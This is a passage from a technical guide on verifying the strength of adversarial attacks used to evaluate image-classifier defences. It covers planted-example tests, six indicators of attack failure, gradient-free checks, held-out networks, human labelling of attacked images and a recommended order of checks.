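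In most cases, testers can make the test harder by adding inner points or moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the corner point. On one defence, the original PGD attack had reduced accuracy to 32.32%, APGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. As the test got harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting, easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then comparing the attack's score with random guessing at that setting.

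Defences that also try to detect attacked images need a second, inverted version of the test, in which the attack has to find an example that the detector flags. This exposes attacks that ignore the detector. One evaluation of such a defence scored 0.26 on the normal version and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack designed for both parts of the defence scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

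Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an attack may find the planted example and still miss natural ones in the original network. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences failed the test, so failing does not make an attack useless. Because every defence in the study turned out to be overrated, the results give little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. The experiments used 512 images per defence and took about 2,500 GPU hours. The method works with any type of attack, but it requires a network whose last layer can be replaced, and unusual designs need their own version of the test.

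### Indicators of attack failure

A cheaper check looks for symptoms in the attack's own run. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six, each with a remedy:

| Symptom | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty step with a smooth approximation |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
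| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools a substitute model but not the target | Attack the whole defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image by any amount | Use a different loss |

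The team used these thresholds. They used ten images each to check the two gradient symptoms and the attack without a limit, and took the other three from the main run, so the checks needed little extra computation.

None of the six indicators was triggered by a PGD attack on an adversarially trained network, which kept 48% accuracy on 100 images. On a k-WTA network, the original evaluation triggered four. Applying the remedies reduced the network's accuracy from 67% to 9%, while the two versions of APGD reduced it only to 35% and 28%. Two indicators were still triggered after the remedies, so the true accuracy may be below 9%.

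The alarm for an attack that fails even without a perturbation limit is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust models, and for every model the attack without a limit failed on at least two of ten images. They call all six evaluations unreliable, but for most of these defences later attacks have barely lowered the accuracy that RobustBench lists. Failure without a limit shows that the attack can get stuck, but the attack may still work well within 8/255. The alarm deserves more weight when the attack fails on every image, as it did for one of the six models, which kept 90% accuracy. A network listed under the same first author, possibly the same model, had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in tests by Scionis and colleagues.

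Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known faults but cannot prove that none remain. It therefore makes sense to combine their indicators with a different attack. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* because earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks are more robust. Their PGD results favoured larger networks. The indicators showed no known failure, and they also ran AutoAttack to check the results further.

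### Attacks that use no gradients

To check whether masked gradients caused a new attack to miss adversarial examples, an experimenter can run Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, on the images that survive. AutoAttack does this in its last step. RobustBench marks a score as potentially unreliable when Square Attack alone gets a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Of the four networks whose accuracy later fell more than two points below AutoAttack's figure, the k-WTA and neural-ODE networks have this mark, but the two with MeanSparse do not. If Square Attack finds no more adversarial examples, that is only weak evidence against masking, because random search needs far more computation than gradient attacks to find the same examples.

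### Networks the attack has not seen

The attack ensembles of Scionis and colleagues did about as well on the 13 held-out networks as on the 17 used to choose the ensembles. Mean optimality scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 100. But the team split the networks at random within each dataset, so related networks ended up in both groups. Nine of the 13 came from a paper or code library that had also supplied one of the 17. For example, the two networks trained against changes to a limited number of values come from the same paper, and one is in each group.

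Results on the other four networks suggest that this has only a small effect, though four are too few to measure it well. With the largest budget, their mean scores were up to 0.3 points lower than those of the nine related networks, depending on the norm. The same unrelated ImageNet network had the lowest held-out score under L1, L2 and L-infinity, but the ensemble still scored higher than AutoAttack on it.

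A more serious limitation is that the score does not count adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses. A small gap between the two groups therefore shows only that the choice of attacks generalizes to similar networks.

Experimenters can make the split more demanding by keeping all networks that share a team, training recipe or base network on the same side. They should also hold out whole kinds of defence, such as certified networks, randomised defences and networks that clean up the image first. The attack may need changes to work on these, and experimenters should report results with and without them. Holding out networks takes little work beyond the attack runs, but it leaves fewer networks for tuning.

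### Whether the image still shows the same thing

If an attack changes an image of a horse so that people see a dog, a network that classifies it as a dog is correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether attacked images still showed their original class. They used the network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

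Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). The average person correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images the network got wrong. If people also correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team had separately predicted that networks' accuracy would level off near 90%, based on how robustness grows with training compute and data.

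The attack probably does not account for all 727. The 2,629 images include 632 that the network misclassified without any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. People also made mistakes on the original images, which are only 32 pixels wide, but their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they labelled the attacked images before the originals.

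Dropping an image from the test may also go too far. People could not recognise the version AutoAttack produced, but another change within the same limit might fool the network and leave the object clear. The higher score of 79.49% is therefore not an upper bound on robustness to valid changes, whereas 73.71% is an upper bound on robustness to all permitted changes.

The problem is probably worse for robust reference models than for ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others that found adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network was robust. When two attacks leave such a network with similar accuracy, the one with the lower figure may be ahead only because it damages more images beyond recognition.

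To check for this, an experimenter can show people a random sample of each attack's successes, mixed with unaltered images, without revealing the network's answer. If 10% of 200 images per attack are unrecognisable, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. A sample of this size can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to confirm that one attack is better than another by one point.

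### The order of the checks

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, since a fault they find would spoil the expensive ones:

1. On about ten images, check that the gradient exists and the loss is stable, and run the attack with no limit on the change.
2. Run the attack on all the images. Confirm that every change is within the limit and that no image the network already misclassified counts as a survivor. Then look for discarded successes, unfinished searches and failed transfers.
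3. Run a gradient-free attack on the surviving images.
4. Plant adversarial examples in the reference model, and run both the new attack and the established one on the altered network.
5. Repeat the comparison on held-out networks, including a certified one and, if possible, one small enough for exact verification.
6. Ask people to label a sample of the successful images.

If any of the first three steps raises an alarm, the tester should fix the problem and run the test again. If an attack still misses the planted examples after repairs, at every difficulty setting where random guessing rarely succeeds, the test should stop. The original network's accuracy under that attack is then no evidence of robustness. If the established attack fails in this way and the new one passes, the new attack's lead on that network is real, but the established attack does not work there.
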